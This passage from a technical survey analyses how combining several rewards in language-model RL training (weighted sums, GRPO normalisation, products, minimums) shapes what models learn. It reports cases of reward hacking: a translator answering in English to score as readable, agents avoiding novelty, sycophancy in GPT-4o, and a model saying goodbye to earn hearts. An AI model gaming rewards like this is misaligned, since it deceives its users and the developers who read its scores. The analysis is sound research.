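| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.1 | 42.2% | 42.2% | 15.5% | (0.48, 0.48) |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.02 | 49.8% | 49.8% | 0.3% | (0.50, 0.50) |
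| 0.52 and 0.48 | 0.1 | 50.7% | 34.0% | 15.3% | (0.57, 0.40) |
| 0.52 and 0.48 | 0.02 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% | (0.88, 0.12) |

With equal weights, both average scores rise steadily as the penalty weakens, but the model almost stops giving the only balanced reply. A developer who watched only the averages would miss this change.

With weights of 0.52 and 0.48, the averages drift towards a corner as well. The ratio between the probabilities of A and B is

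$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{w_1 - w_2}{\beta}\right)$$

The weights differ by only 0.04, but the weaker the penalty, the more strongly this difference favors A. At β = 0.1, A is about 1.5 times as likely as B, and at β = 0.02, about 7.4 times. At β = 0.001, the value DeepSeek used, A would be about $10^{17}$ times as likely if training reached the optimum.

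When the weights are equal, A and B tie and the exponential factor is 1, so they keep the ratio they had in the starting model, however small β becomes. If the starting model gives A nine times as often as B, the averages approach (0.9, 0.1). This result is close to a corner despite the equal weights, and the starting model alone determines which corner.

Replacing the starting model during the run, as DeepSeek did every 400 steps, weakens the penalty further. Each round multiplies the current probabilities by the same exponential factor, so $k$ rounds that each reach their optimum have the same effect as one round with β divided by $k$. Real rounds may stop short of the optimum, but replacing the starting model still weakens the penalty.

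The penalty does favour compromises in one way, by making the optimum unique for every choice of weights. The flat edge disappears, and the policy moves smoothly from B to A as the weights change. But most of this shift happens within a narrow range of weights. Leaving C aside, A's share rises from 10% to 90% as its weight goes from 0.39 to 0.61 if β is 0.1, and from 0.478 to 0.522 if β is 0.02.

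In Jiang and colleagues' general formula, the speed at which a change in the weights moves the policy along the front is proportional to $1/\beta$ and to the variance of $r_1 - r_2$, the difference between a reply's two scores. This variance is largest when the policy gives A and B equally often, so a small change in the weights then has a large effect. Once nearly every reply is A, the variance is close to zero and further changes do very little. A developer who tries a few evenly spaced weights can easily miss the range in which the trade-off happens.

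### Does a non-convex network change the result?

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reject the convexity result for language models. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, they argue that fixed-weight sums miss the parts of the front that curve inward, and that this is especially serious for language models because randomly sampled outputs create "highly non-linear and non-convex mappings" from the model's parameters to its objectives. They propose changing the weights during training instead.

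Lu and colleagues are right about the mapping from parameters to average scores, but it doesn't determine the shape of the front. For example, a policy might have a single parameter $\theta$ and give answer A with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and answer B otherwise. Each average score is then an S-shaped function of $\theta$, which is neither convex nor concave, but all the attainable averages lie on the straight line between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the scores of the two answers. The front depends on which averages the model can reach, and a complicated mapping doesn't by itself make it curve inward. Random sampling, which Lu and colleagues treat as part of the problem, lets the model reach the averages between those two points.

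Jiang and colleagues make the same distinction in general terms. They show that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is usually a non-convex problem when written in terms of the policy, but becomes strongly convex when rewritten in terms of how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. If the policy visits every state often enough, each Pareto-optimal point can then be reached with some choice of weights.

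An older DeepMind experiment confirms the geometric argument for single choices but does not contradict the result about averages. In *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning*, Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2021) tested a task in which the agent chooses one number and receives two rewards. When the front formed by the scores of single actions curved inward, weighted sums found only the extremes, whatever the weights. A policy that randomised between the two extreme actions would score above that curve on average.

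The result about averages can fail if the model is unable to represent the mixtures. Suppose a reply has two words, each of which is either "a" or "b". The reply "aa" scores (1, 0), "bb" scores (0, 1), and the two mixed replies score (0, 0). A model that picks each word independently, choosing "a" with probability $p$, has average scores

$$x = p^2, \qquad y = (1-p)^2$$

These averages satisfy $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y} = 1$, the inward-curving front with exponent 1/2. At $p = 0.5$ they are (0.25, 0.25), and a weighted sum is always highest at one of the ends. A model that can read its own first word can average (0.5, 0.5) by choosing that word at random and then repeating it. Language models read what they have already written, so this particular inward curve shouldn't affect them.

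Subtler limits may make the attainable set non-convex. The same parameters produce the replies to every prompt, so a model can't always adjust its mixture of replies for one prompt without affecting the others. The limits are tighter if developers train only a small set of added parameters, a common way to save memory. In related theoretical work, Grand-Clément points out that policies that ignore their own history can have a non-convex attainable set if the transitions differ between the scenarios a policy has to handle, even though the set for all policies is convex. The size of such dents in real language models has to be measured, because it can't be inferred from the non-convexity of the network.

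Imperfect training causes a different problem. The convexity result describes the averages that a policy could reach, but a training run can stop well short of them. If training works better for some weights than for others, the measured points may show a dent that isn't in the attainable set. Training can also make a reply too rare to reinforce later. When C has a probability of 0.3%, only about one in 20 groups of 16 samples contains it. If a developer then changed the reward to favour C, most updates would have no example of it to reinforce, so the policy could stay near the corner that the old reward had driven it to.

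### Fronts that researchers have measured

The direct test is to train with several different weights and plot the resulting averages. Each point requires a separate training run, so researchers have looked for methods that need fewer runs. Rewarded Soups, introduced in 2023, trains one model for each reward and then averages the models' parameters in different proportions. Averaging parameters is different from mixing replies, so the convexity result doesn't guarantee that the averaged models are any good. The original justification for the method assumes that each reward is a quadratic function of the parameters, a condition that Li and colleagues call "highly restrictive".

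Zhong and colleagues also measured fronts on problems with up to ten components, using one model that takes the weights as input. They report that the fronts were convex, in line with their theory. Since they maximise and their theory concerns a convex attainable set, "convex" here means that the fronts bulge outward.

Jiang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, to summarise Reddit posts, with one reward model for summary quality and another for faithfulness to the post. They set β to 0.05 and did a separate run for each of six evenly spaced weights on quality, from 0 to 1. The results did not collapse onto two corners, but they were unevenly spread, and the largest gap between neighbouring points was 5.9 times the smallest. When the researchers chose the weights to space the points evenly, that ratio fell to 2.9 and the area covered by the front grew by 7%. Averaging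 the parameters of the two end models, as in Rewarded Soups, worked much worse. It covered about a fifth of the area that the evenly spaced weights covered, and its largest gap was 161 times its smallest.

The same paper includes tests on two artificial fronts with an unfavourable shape, one of them a quarter circle with both scores to be minimised. The method had to pick a single point on each front and couldn't mix points, and evenly spaced weights found only the two ends. So the collapse that the geometric argument predicts occurred for single choices but not for the language model's averages.

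Lu and colleagues' runs with fixed weights also show no collapse. With GRPO, raising the weight on accuracy from 0.25 to 0.5 left average accuracy between 83% and 84%. But all these measurements are averages over many prompts. The summarisation points, for example, come from ten batches of 64 posts each. A model that alternated between polished but unfaithful summaries and faithful but clumsy ones could produce the same points as a model that balanced the two qualities in every summary.

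## Why does the easiest or most variable reward win, even with equal weights?

Equal weights don't give rewards equal influence on training, because each update depends on how the scores differ among the replies the policy has just sampled. A reward that varies widely, or one that the policy can earn easily, may therefore dominate even if the Pareto front bulges outward and a good compromise is available. A reward with a loophole can also dominate, because the policy can keep raising the score while the quality that the reward was meant to measure gets worse.

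### How variance sets a reward's influence

Suppose one reward component ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 across a group of replies, and another ranges from 0 to 10. The second component determines nearly every comparison between totals, whatever the developer intended by setting both weights to 1.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, measure a component's influence by its correlation with the advantage. Write $\sigma_i$ for the standard deviation of component $r_i$ among the replies to a prompt, and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the total. Their Theorem 1, which assumes a very large group, is

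$$\text{Corr}(r_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} \text{Cov}(r_i, r_j)}{\sigma_i\,\sigma}$$

GRPO computes the advantage by subtracting the mean from the total and dividing by a constant. Neither step affects a correlation, so a component has the same correlation with the advantage as with the total. Its covariance with the total is its own variance plus its covariances with the other components. Dividing this by the standard deviations of the component and the total gives the formula.

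For independent rewards, the covariances are zero and the formula reduces to $\sigma_i/\sigma$. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, as in a simulation by Ichihara and colleagues, the total has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{26} \approx 5.10$, so their correlations with the total are 0.20 and 0.98. If both rewards are normally distributed and we compare two random replies, the one with the higher total scores lower on the first reward 44% of the time.

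Their remedy, also called MO-GRPO, normalises each reward separately before adding them. It subtracts the reward's group mean and divides by the reward's standard deviation. Two independent rewards then each have a correlation of $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ with the advantage. GDPO, NVIDIA's method, does the same and then rescales the results across the whole batch of prompts.

The imbalance gets worse if the rewards conflict. For the same standard deviations of 1 and 5, the theorem gives these correlations with the advantage:

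| Correlation between the two rewards | Less variable reward, GRPO | More variable reward, GRPO | Either reward after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| −0.2 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| −0.5 | −0.33 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

Suppose a small update changes each reply's probability in proportion to its advantage. The update raises a component's average if this correlation is positive and lowers it if the correlation is negative. In the last row, therefore, training reduces the less variable reward.

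GRPO's calculation is correct here, since the second reward has more points to gain. The developer's mistake is to assume that a point means the same thing on both scales.

Leaving out the division by the total's standard deviation, as DeepSeek-V3.2 does, doesn't help with this problem, because the division rescales all the advantages in a group by the same factor. Ichihara and colleagues derive the same correlations for that variant. *CorrGRPO* (2026) gives an example in which one large-scale reward accounts for 91% of the total's variance, and proposes a divisor that ignores the rewards' scales. But it keeps the plain total in the numerator, so the large reward still determines which replies in a group are above average.

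Ichihara and colleagues also tested MO-GRPO on a bandit problem, in which the policy repeatedly chooses one of 50 options. Each of the three rewards was the option's true value plus noise, with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1, and the second also had a tenth of the first subtracted from it. GRPO improved the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO raised all three. However, the same option was best on average for every reward, so the experiment tests the effect of noise rather than conflict between rewards. If the policy picks options at random, the sum of the raw rewards correlates with an option's true value at only about 0.3. Normalising the rewards raises the correlation to about 0.9, because the most precise reward then counts as much as the noisiest.

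### A translation model that stopped translating

The rewards do conflict in the translation experiments of Ichihara and colleagues, who trained three small models to translate English into easy-to-read Japanese. The two equally weighted rewards were BLEURT, a learned metric that estimates accuracy by comparing a translation with a reference, and jReadability, which scores how easy a Japanese text is to read. GPT-4o mini, which was not used in training, then judged each trained model's translations against the same model's translations from before training.

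| Model | Training | Accuracy | Readability | Judge's preference over starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | – |
| Llama 3B | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Llama 3B | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |
| Sarashina 3B | None | 0.66 | 0.70 | – |
| Sarashina 3B | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina 3B | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen 3B | None | 0.67 | 0.66 | – |
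| Qwen 3B | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| Qwen 3B | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |

GRPO raised Llama's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the trained model replied with a simplified sentence entirely in English, which scored 0.99 for readability because it contained no difficult Japanese words.

Readability was the more variable reward. The standard deviation of Llama's readability scores across the test texts was 2.4 to 3.4 times that of its accuracy scores, depending on the type of text. If the two rewards were independent, a ratio of 3 would give readability a correlation of 0.95 with the advantage and accuracy a correlation of 0.32.

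A lower accuracy score didn't always mean a worse translation. All three models lost some accuracy under GRPO, but the judge preferred the trained version of Sarashina in 66% of comparisons and that of Qwen in 53%. Only Llama got worse overall. Among larger models, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen gained readability with no loss of accuracy, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama lost 0.02 on accuracy and gained 0.03 on readability.

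Variance can't be the whole explanation, because even a perfect optimiser of the unnormalised sum would choose the English sentence over the Japanese translation from the model trained with MO-GRPO. The English sentence scored 0.57 for accuracy and 1.56 in total. The Japanese translation scored 0.69 for accuracy and 0.40 for readability, a total of 1.09.

A second experiment, on translation into Chinese, helps separate the effect of the loophole from that of the variance. Before training, 14.7% of Llama's outputs were not in Chinese. GRPO raised this share to 68.7%, and MO-GRPO lowered it to 5.6%. Ichihara and colleagues then added a large penalty for text in the wrong language, and GRPO's share fell to 1.2%. With the penalty, the judge preferred GRPO's translations to the starting model's in 71.5% of comparisons, up from 33.2% without it. MO-GRPO reached 74.0% with the penalty, so the penalty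 removed most of the difference between the two methods.

The Japanese model also didn't sacrifice accuracy when the researchers estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation on older data and kept those values fixed throughout training. Better fixed weights would therefore have been enough in this case. Per-reward normalisation finds such weights automatically, but it aims to give each reward equal influence. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that this is the wrong goal when one reward matters more or is more reliable, as with safety and style.

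MO-GRPO can also avoid sacrificing one reward by making little progress on any of them. For general instructions, Ichihara and colleagues combined a reward model for quality with a reward for matching the length of a reference answer. GRPO raised Llama's quality score from 5.26 to 5.56 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.37. With MO-GRPO the scores were 5.28 and 0.42, almost unchanged from before training. Ichihara and colleagues regard this as the right result for conflicting rewards, but a developer might not think so small a gain justifies the cost of training.

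### Different replies with the same advantage

Adding the rewards before normalising also discards information. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two replies and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. Suppose the first reply earns neither reward. If the second earns one of them, the totals are (0, 1), and if it earns both, the totals are (0, 2). In both cases GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which is twice as large in the second case, so the advantages are always (−0.71, 0.71). (These figures use the version of the standard deviation that divides by one less than the number of replies.)

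Per-reward normalisation distinguishes the two cases. If the replies differ on only one reward, that reward contributes (−0.71, 0.71) and the tied one contributes nothing. If one reply earns both rewards and the other earns neither, the contributions add up to (−1.41, 1.41), so training reinforces the better reply twice as strongly as when it wins on only one reward.

*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves the general point that GRPO can't distinguish replies in a group that reach the same total in different ways. The reckless answer, the partial answer and the refusal in the medical example are such replies. It also shows that per-reward normalisation can usually tell them apart, but this doesn't mean that it favours the balanced reply. Apart from a constant, the normalised sum of two components is

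$$\frac{r_1}{\sigma_1} + \frac{r_2}{\sigma_2}$$

This is still a weighted sum, with weights that depend on the group. In the medical example, both rewards have the same standard deviation, so the three replies still tie. If they differed, the extreme reply that did best on the less variable reward would have the highest normalised sum, and the partial answer would come second.

Liu and colleagues overstate GDPO's benefit in one example. Three replies score (1, 1, 0) on the first reward and (0, 0, 1) on the second, so every total is 1 and GRPO gives each reply an advantage of zero. GDPO's separate contributions, (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), also add up to zero for each reply, although the paper says GDPO would give non-zero advantages here. With two equally weighted rewards, the contributions always cancel if every reply in the group has the same total.

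Their main test of the method was tool calling, in which a model must name the right software tool and supply the right inputs in a set format. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward was 0 or 1. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 100 steps with four replies per prompt and averaged the results over five runs.

| Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
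| None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

GDPO's advantage over GRPO was smaller for the 3-billion-parameter model, at 1.7 percentage points on accuracy and 0.6 on format. The variant that leaves out the division never learned the format, even though this change lets it distinguish (0, 1) from (0, 2). Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable training.

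The difference in reward scales may be a more specific reason. For example, all four replies in one group might make equally wrong tool calls, with only one in the right format. In another group, one reply might make the right call while the other three score −3. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the best reply an advantage of +1.73 in both groups. Without the division, the advantage is 0.75 for the right format and 4.5 for the right call, so the format reward has much less influence. This explains slow learning better than it explains a fall from 4.74% to zero. Replies in some other format may also have earned higher correctness rewards, in which case the larger correctness reward would have pushed the format reward down.

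### Small rewards in groups where every attempt fails

Dividing by the standard deviation strengthened a useful small reward in the tool-calling runs, but it can also strengthen a harmful one. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained agents in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. An agent earned 10 points for completing a task and nothing for failing. Because successes were rare at first, Wang also gave the agent a small reward for predicting its next observation.

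Suppose every attempt in a group fails. Let $C$ be the reward they all share, $s_i$ the prediction score of attempt $i$, and $\lambda$ the small weight on that score. The total is $R_i = C + \lambda s_i$, and the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{\lambda\,(s_i - \bar{s})}{\lambda\,\sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma_s}$$

where $\bar{s}$ and $\sigma_s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the prediction scores. The weight cancels, so prediction drives the whole update in that group however small $\lambda$ is.

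Wang tried weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 for the prediction reward. In every run, the agents' predictions became almost perfect and their success rate on the tasks fell to 1% or less. The agents had learned to stay in situations where nothing unexpected happened. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the success rate returned to the level of agents trained without the prediction reward.

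The weight cancels exactly only if nothing else in the total reward varies within the group. Wang's total also included a small penalty for invalid actions, so the result holds only if the prediction reward supplied most of the variation. GDPO applies the weights after normalising, so a small weight should stay small as long as other groups in the batch contain successes. If no group contains a success, GDPO's final rescaling across the batch cancels the weight again.

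### Easy rewards and temporary sacrifices

Success in ALFWorld was also much harder to learn than prediction. A simple example isolates the effect of difficulty. A policy has two independent behaviours, each worth one point and controlled by its own parameter. At the start, the easy behaviour appears in half the replies and the hard one in 1%. If a behaviour has probability $p$, gradient ascent on the average reward changes its parameter at a rate proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is initially 0.25 for the easy behaviour and about 0.01 for the hard one. The hard behaviour takes about nine times as long to reach 90%.

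The easiest reward wins because of sampling. With 16 replies per prompt, 85% of groups at first contain no example of the hard behaviour to reinforce. An easy behaviour may also be the same for every prompt. For example, a model can shorten any reply by leaving things out, whereas each mathematics problem needs its own solution.

Liu and colleagues observed this with two rewards worth 0 or 1, one for a correct answer and the other for using no more than 4,000 tokens. They trained three models on competition mathematics for 500 steps. In the training curves for the smallest model, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, almost all replies met the length limit within about 100 steps with both GRPO and GDPO, and correctness dipped at the same time. Correctness then recovered, more so with GDPO, but with GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

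On AIME, the hardest of the five test sets, the final results were as follows.

| Model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Over the limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
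| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Over the limit | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Normalisation recovered nearly all the lost accuracy for the smallest model, but only about a quarter of it for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. On the other test sets, the models mostly kept their accuracy or improved. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, for example, rose from 62.0% on the AMC competitions to 64.5% with GRPO and 69.0% with GDPO. The lasting losses were therefore concentrated on the problems where the original models had written the longest solutions. Some of those problems may need more than 4,000 tokens, in which case no method of normalisation could recover the lost accuracy.

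This kind of sacrifice can be temporary when the easy reward has a ceiling. Once every reply in a group meets the length limit, the length reward adds the same amount to every total and drops out of the advantage, leaving correctness to drive the updates. Correctness can then recover if short, correct solutions exist and early training hasn't made them too rare to reinforce. If the easy reward can keep rising, correctness won't recover.

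Per-reward normalisation can delay this recovery. If 15 of 16 replies meet the limit, normalisation gives the long one a score of −3.87 on length. If only one of 16 replies is correct, its normalised score on correctness is +3.87. A nearly satisfied reward therefore has as much influence as one that the policy rarely earns, in any group where both vary. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* proposes multiplying each normalised component by

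$$(1 - s)^{\gamma}$$

where $s$ is the average reward in the batch as a share of its possible range, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the discount. With $\gamma = 1$, a reward at 95% of its range keeps 5% of its weight, while one at 40% keeps 60%. In mathematics tests with two and three rewards, this gave higher accuracy than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, with gains of up to 5% on AIME 2024. Each of those results comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller differences may be chance.

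How hard a reward is to earn also depends on the starting policy. Kim, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposer*, trained models to turn digital sheet music into short programs that play it. They used GDPO with one reward for reproducing the right notes and another for readable code. An ordinary Qwen3-8B model soon settled on short lists of notes that ran without errors but captured little of the music. When they first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 example programs, both rewards rose steadily. On one test set, the fine-tuned model's score for reproducing the notes rose from 0.46 to 0.73 during reinforcement learning, and its readability score rose from 0.58 to 0.74.

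Kim and colleagues also found that raising the weight on readability made the code more readable but less faithful. Liu and colleagues, however, found that moderate changes to the length weight had little effect. This may be because the preparatory fine-tuning had left neither music reward much easier to earn than the other.

### Rewards that can rise without limit

A reward without a ceiling can outweigh a bounded one at any fixed weights. Suppose that $r_1$ lies between 0 and 1 and $r_2$ has no upper limit. In the sum $w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2$, reducing $r_1$ to 0 lowers the total by at most $w_1$, and an increase of $w_1/w_2$ in $r_2$ makes up for it. That increase is 9 with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and 99 with weights of 0.99 and 0.01. A larger weight on $r_1$ raises the required increase in $r_2$ but keeps it finite.

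This might be acceptable if $r_2$ measured something that users wanted in unlimited amounts. The danger is that $r_2$ is an imperfect score and its enormous values are errors. The KL penalty is the usual safeguard against replies with such values.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this safeguard can fail. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They treat the reward as the sum of a reply's true quality and an error. The result depends on whether the reward is *heavy-tailed*, meaning the probability of a score above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as $t$ grows.

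Their proof constructs a policy that cheats very rarely. It takes the starting model and raises the total probability of replies scoring above $t$ to $c/t$, for some constant $c$. Those replies then add roughly $c$ or more to the average reward. If they originally had a total probability of $q_t$, the KL distance from the starting model is approximately

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{q_t}$$

The following figures are for $c = 10$. The starting model scores above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$ in the heavy-tailed case and $e^{-t}$ in the light-tailed case.

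| Score $t$ | Share of replies above $t$ in the new policy | KL distance, heavy tail | KL distance, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

In the light-tailed case, raising the average reward by about 10 always requires a KL distance of about 10. In the heavy-tailed case, the required distance shrinks towards zero as the cheating becomes rarer and more extreme. In the last row, 9,999 replies in 10,000 are essentially unchanged, so the average quality is about the same, yet the average reward has risen by at least 10. No positive β prevents this, and the exact formula for the best policy under a KL penalty breaks down because the constant $Z$ that makes the probabilities add up to 1 becomes infinite.

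The result also applies to weighted sums, because if one component is heavy-tailed and the others are bounded, the total is heavy-tailed for any positive weight on that component. Capping the component removes the problem, and Kwa and colleagues recommend bounded or light-tailed rewards for this reason. But they note that if the true goal has rare but very large gains and losses, as in stock trading, a cap makes the policy ignore them.

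Their experiments suggest that ordinary reward models don't have this problem. They tested two open models on tens of thousands of token sequences, some random and some written by a language model, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for sequences that Starling 7B-alpha, one of the two, would score unusually highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for normal replies, but was extremely improbable under the starting model. Using it in 1% of replies would add less than 0.03 to the average reward and result in a KL distance of more than 13 from the starting model. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so it can't rule out more extreme scores.

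Light-tailed error doesn't guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty improves true quality without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper bound. But they expect real errors to depend on quality, and they give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of quality and optimisation still produces no benefit. A model can also game a reward that has an upper limit. The English "translation" raised the total reward because readability rose by more than accuracy fell.

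### User feedback as an extra reward

The best-known case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt two days later and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

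According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable replies, and that this probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

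The theorem of Ichihara and colleagues shows how an extra reward can have this effect even if the weight on the primary reward stays the same. If the primary reward were the only one, its correlation with the total would be 1. Adding an independent reward with the same weight and standard deviation would lower that to 0.71. If the new reward conflicted with the primary one, the correlation would fall further. OpenAI didn't publish the weights or variances, so we can't check whether this happened.

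OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and changes to memory and training data in the same update may also have contributed. The company's tests had looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no test before release specifically measured sycophancy. The trade-off was therefore implicit, although the quality that suffered may never have had its own reward component.

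Meta ran a more controlled experiment with a similar signal. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would respond to a message with a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, varying the weight on this reward while keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety fixed. They tested each version on at least a million user prompts.

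| Weight on predicted Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The reward was the predicted probability that a reply would receive a Love reaction (a heart), so it couldn't exceed 1, but the model still learned to exploit it. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one in the training data. The trained models ended conversations more readily and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Each reward model scored its own set of prompts, so helpfulness could suffer even though no reply's score combined helpfulness with the chance of a Love reaction.

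Han and colleagues found that trying several weights effectively limited the gaming. At a weight of 0.1, the model said goodbye more often but didn't keep repeating it. At 0.3, it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, including to a user who was typing gibberish.

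## How do products, geometric means and minimums change what is rewarded?

A *balanced reward* is a combined reward that is high only if all of a reply's components are fairly high. Per-reward normalisation doesn't produce one, because the normalised rewards are still summed, so a high score on one component can make up for a low score on another. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL post-training, adds up five components to score an agent and says this kind of reward "describes a good agent without requiring one". Multiplying the components or taking the lowest comes closer to requiring one, but how close depends on the formula and the scale of the scores.

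GRPO rewards each reply separately, so a policy that alternates between replies scoring (1, 0) and (0, 1) receives a product reward of zero every time, even if its average scores are balanced.

### From the average to the minimum

Most of the candidates belong to one family. For $N$ positive scores, the *power mean* of order $p$ is

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_j^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

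With $p = 1$ this is the arithmetic mean. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, $(r_1 r_2 \cdots r_N)^{1/N}$, which ranks replies in the same order as the product. With $p = -1$ it is the harmonic mean, $N$ divided by the sum of $1/r_j$, which *Self-Harmony* (2025) tests as a reward. As $p$ approaches minus infinity, it becomes the minimum. If all the scores are equal, every $p$ gives that score. Otherwise, a lower $p$ gives a lower result because low scores count for more.

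Compare a lopsided reply with one that is equally poor on both components:

| Rule | Order $p$ | Reward for (0.9, 0.1) | Reward for (0.25, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Minimum | −∞ | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The geometric mean still scores the lopsided reply higher, even though Gao and colleagues describe it as a differentiable logical "AND", because doubling one score always makes up for halving the other. The ranking reverses when the order of the power mean falls below about −0.31, which is between the geometric mean (order 0) and the harmonic mean (order −1).

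If the scores measure style and brevity, (0.9, 0.1) may well be the better reply, but if a safety score of 0.1 means that someone could get hurt, the geometric mean is too lenient. It also becomes more lenient toward a single low score as components are added. With ten components, a reply that scores 1 on nine and 0.2 on the last has a geometric mean of 0.851, slightly more than a reply that scores 0.85 on everything.

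### Which improvement pays most?

The slope of the reward with respect to one component measures how much a small gain on that component raises the reward. The slopes therefore predict which of two similar replies will score higher, and so which small changes training will reinforce. GRPO never calculates them, because it only compares the rewards of finished replies. The slopes for the reply (0.9, 0.1) are as follows.

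| Rule | Slope for component $j$ | On the 0.9 | On the 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | $1/N$ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Geometric mean | $R/(N r_j)$ | 0.17 | 1.50 |
| Harmonic mean | $R^2/(N r_j^2)$ | 0.02 | 1.62 |
| Minimum | 1 for the lowest, 0 for the rest | 0 | 1 |

Here $R$ is the reward that the rule gives the reply. Under the arithmetic mean, equal gains in either component raise $R$ by the same amount, so the policy gains most by raising whichever is easier. Under the geometric mean, a small gain in the weak component raises $R$ nine times as much as the same gain in the strong one. But if the strong component is more than nine times as easy to raise, the policy still does better by raising that one.

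The factor $R$ in the geometric mean's slope also makes a gain on one component worth more when the others are good, as Gao and colleagues point out. When the second score is 0.1, raising it adds to the reward at a rate of 1.5 per unit if the first score is 0.9, but only 0.5 per unit if the first is also 0.1.

With a minimum, a reply's reward rises only when its lowest score rises. Replies scoring (0.25, 0.25) and (0.25, 1) therefore get the same reward, although the second matches the first on one score and beats it on the other. Training on the minimum does not favor the second reply over the first.

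### The product on an inward-curving front

On the family of fronts $x^p + y^p = 1$, a weighted sum finds the middle only when $p$ is greater than 1. (This $p$ sets the shape of the front and has nothing to do with the order of a power mean.) The product finds the middle for every positive $p$. To see this, write $u = x^p$ and $v = y^p$, so that $u + v = 1$. Then

$$xy = (uv)^{1/p} = \big(u(1-u)\big)^{1/p}$$

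The expression $u(1-u)$ is largest at $u = 1/2$, where $x = y$. On the inward-curving front with $p = 1/2$, this point is (0.25, 0.25), where the equally weighted sum is lowest.

Weights also work better in a product, where they become exponents. Maximising $x^a y^b$ with $a + b = 1$ gives $u = a$, so the best point moves smoothly along the front as $a$ changes. For $p = 1/2$ and $a = 0.3$, the best point is (0.09, 0.49), a compromise that no weighted sum can select.

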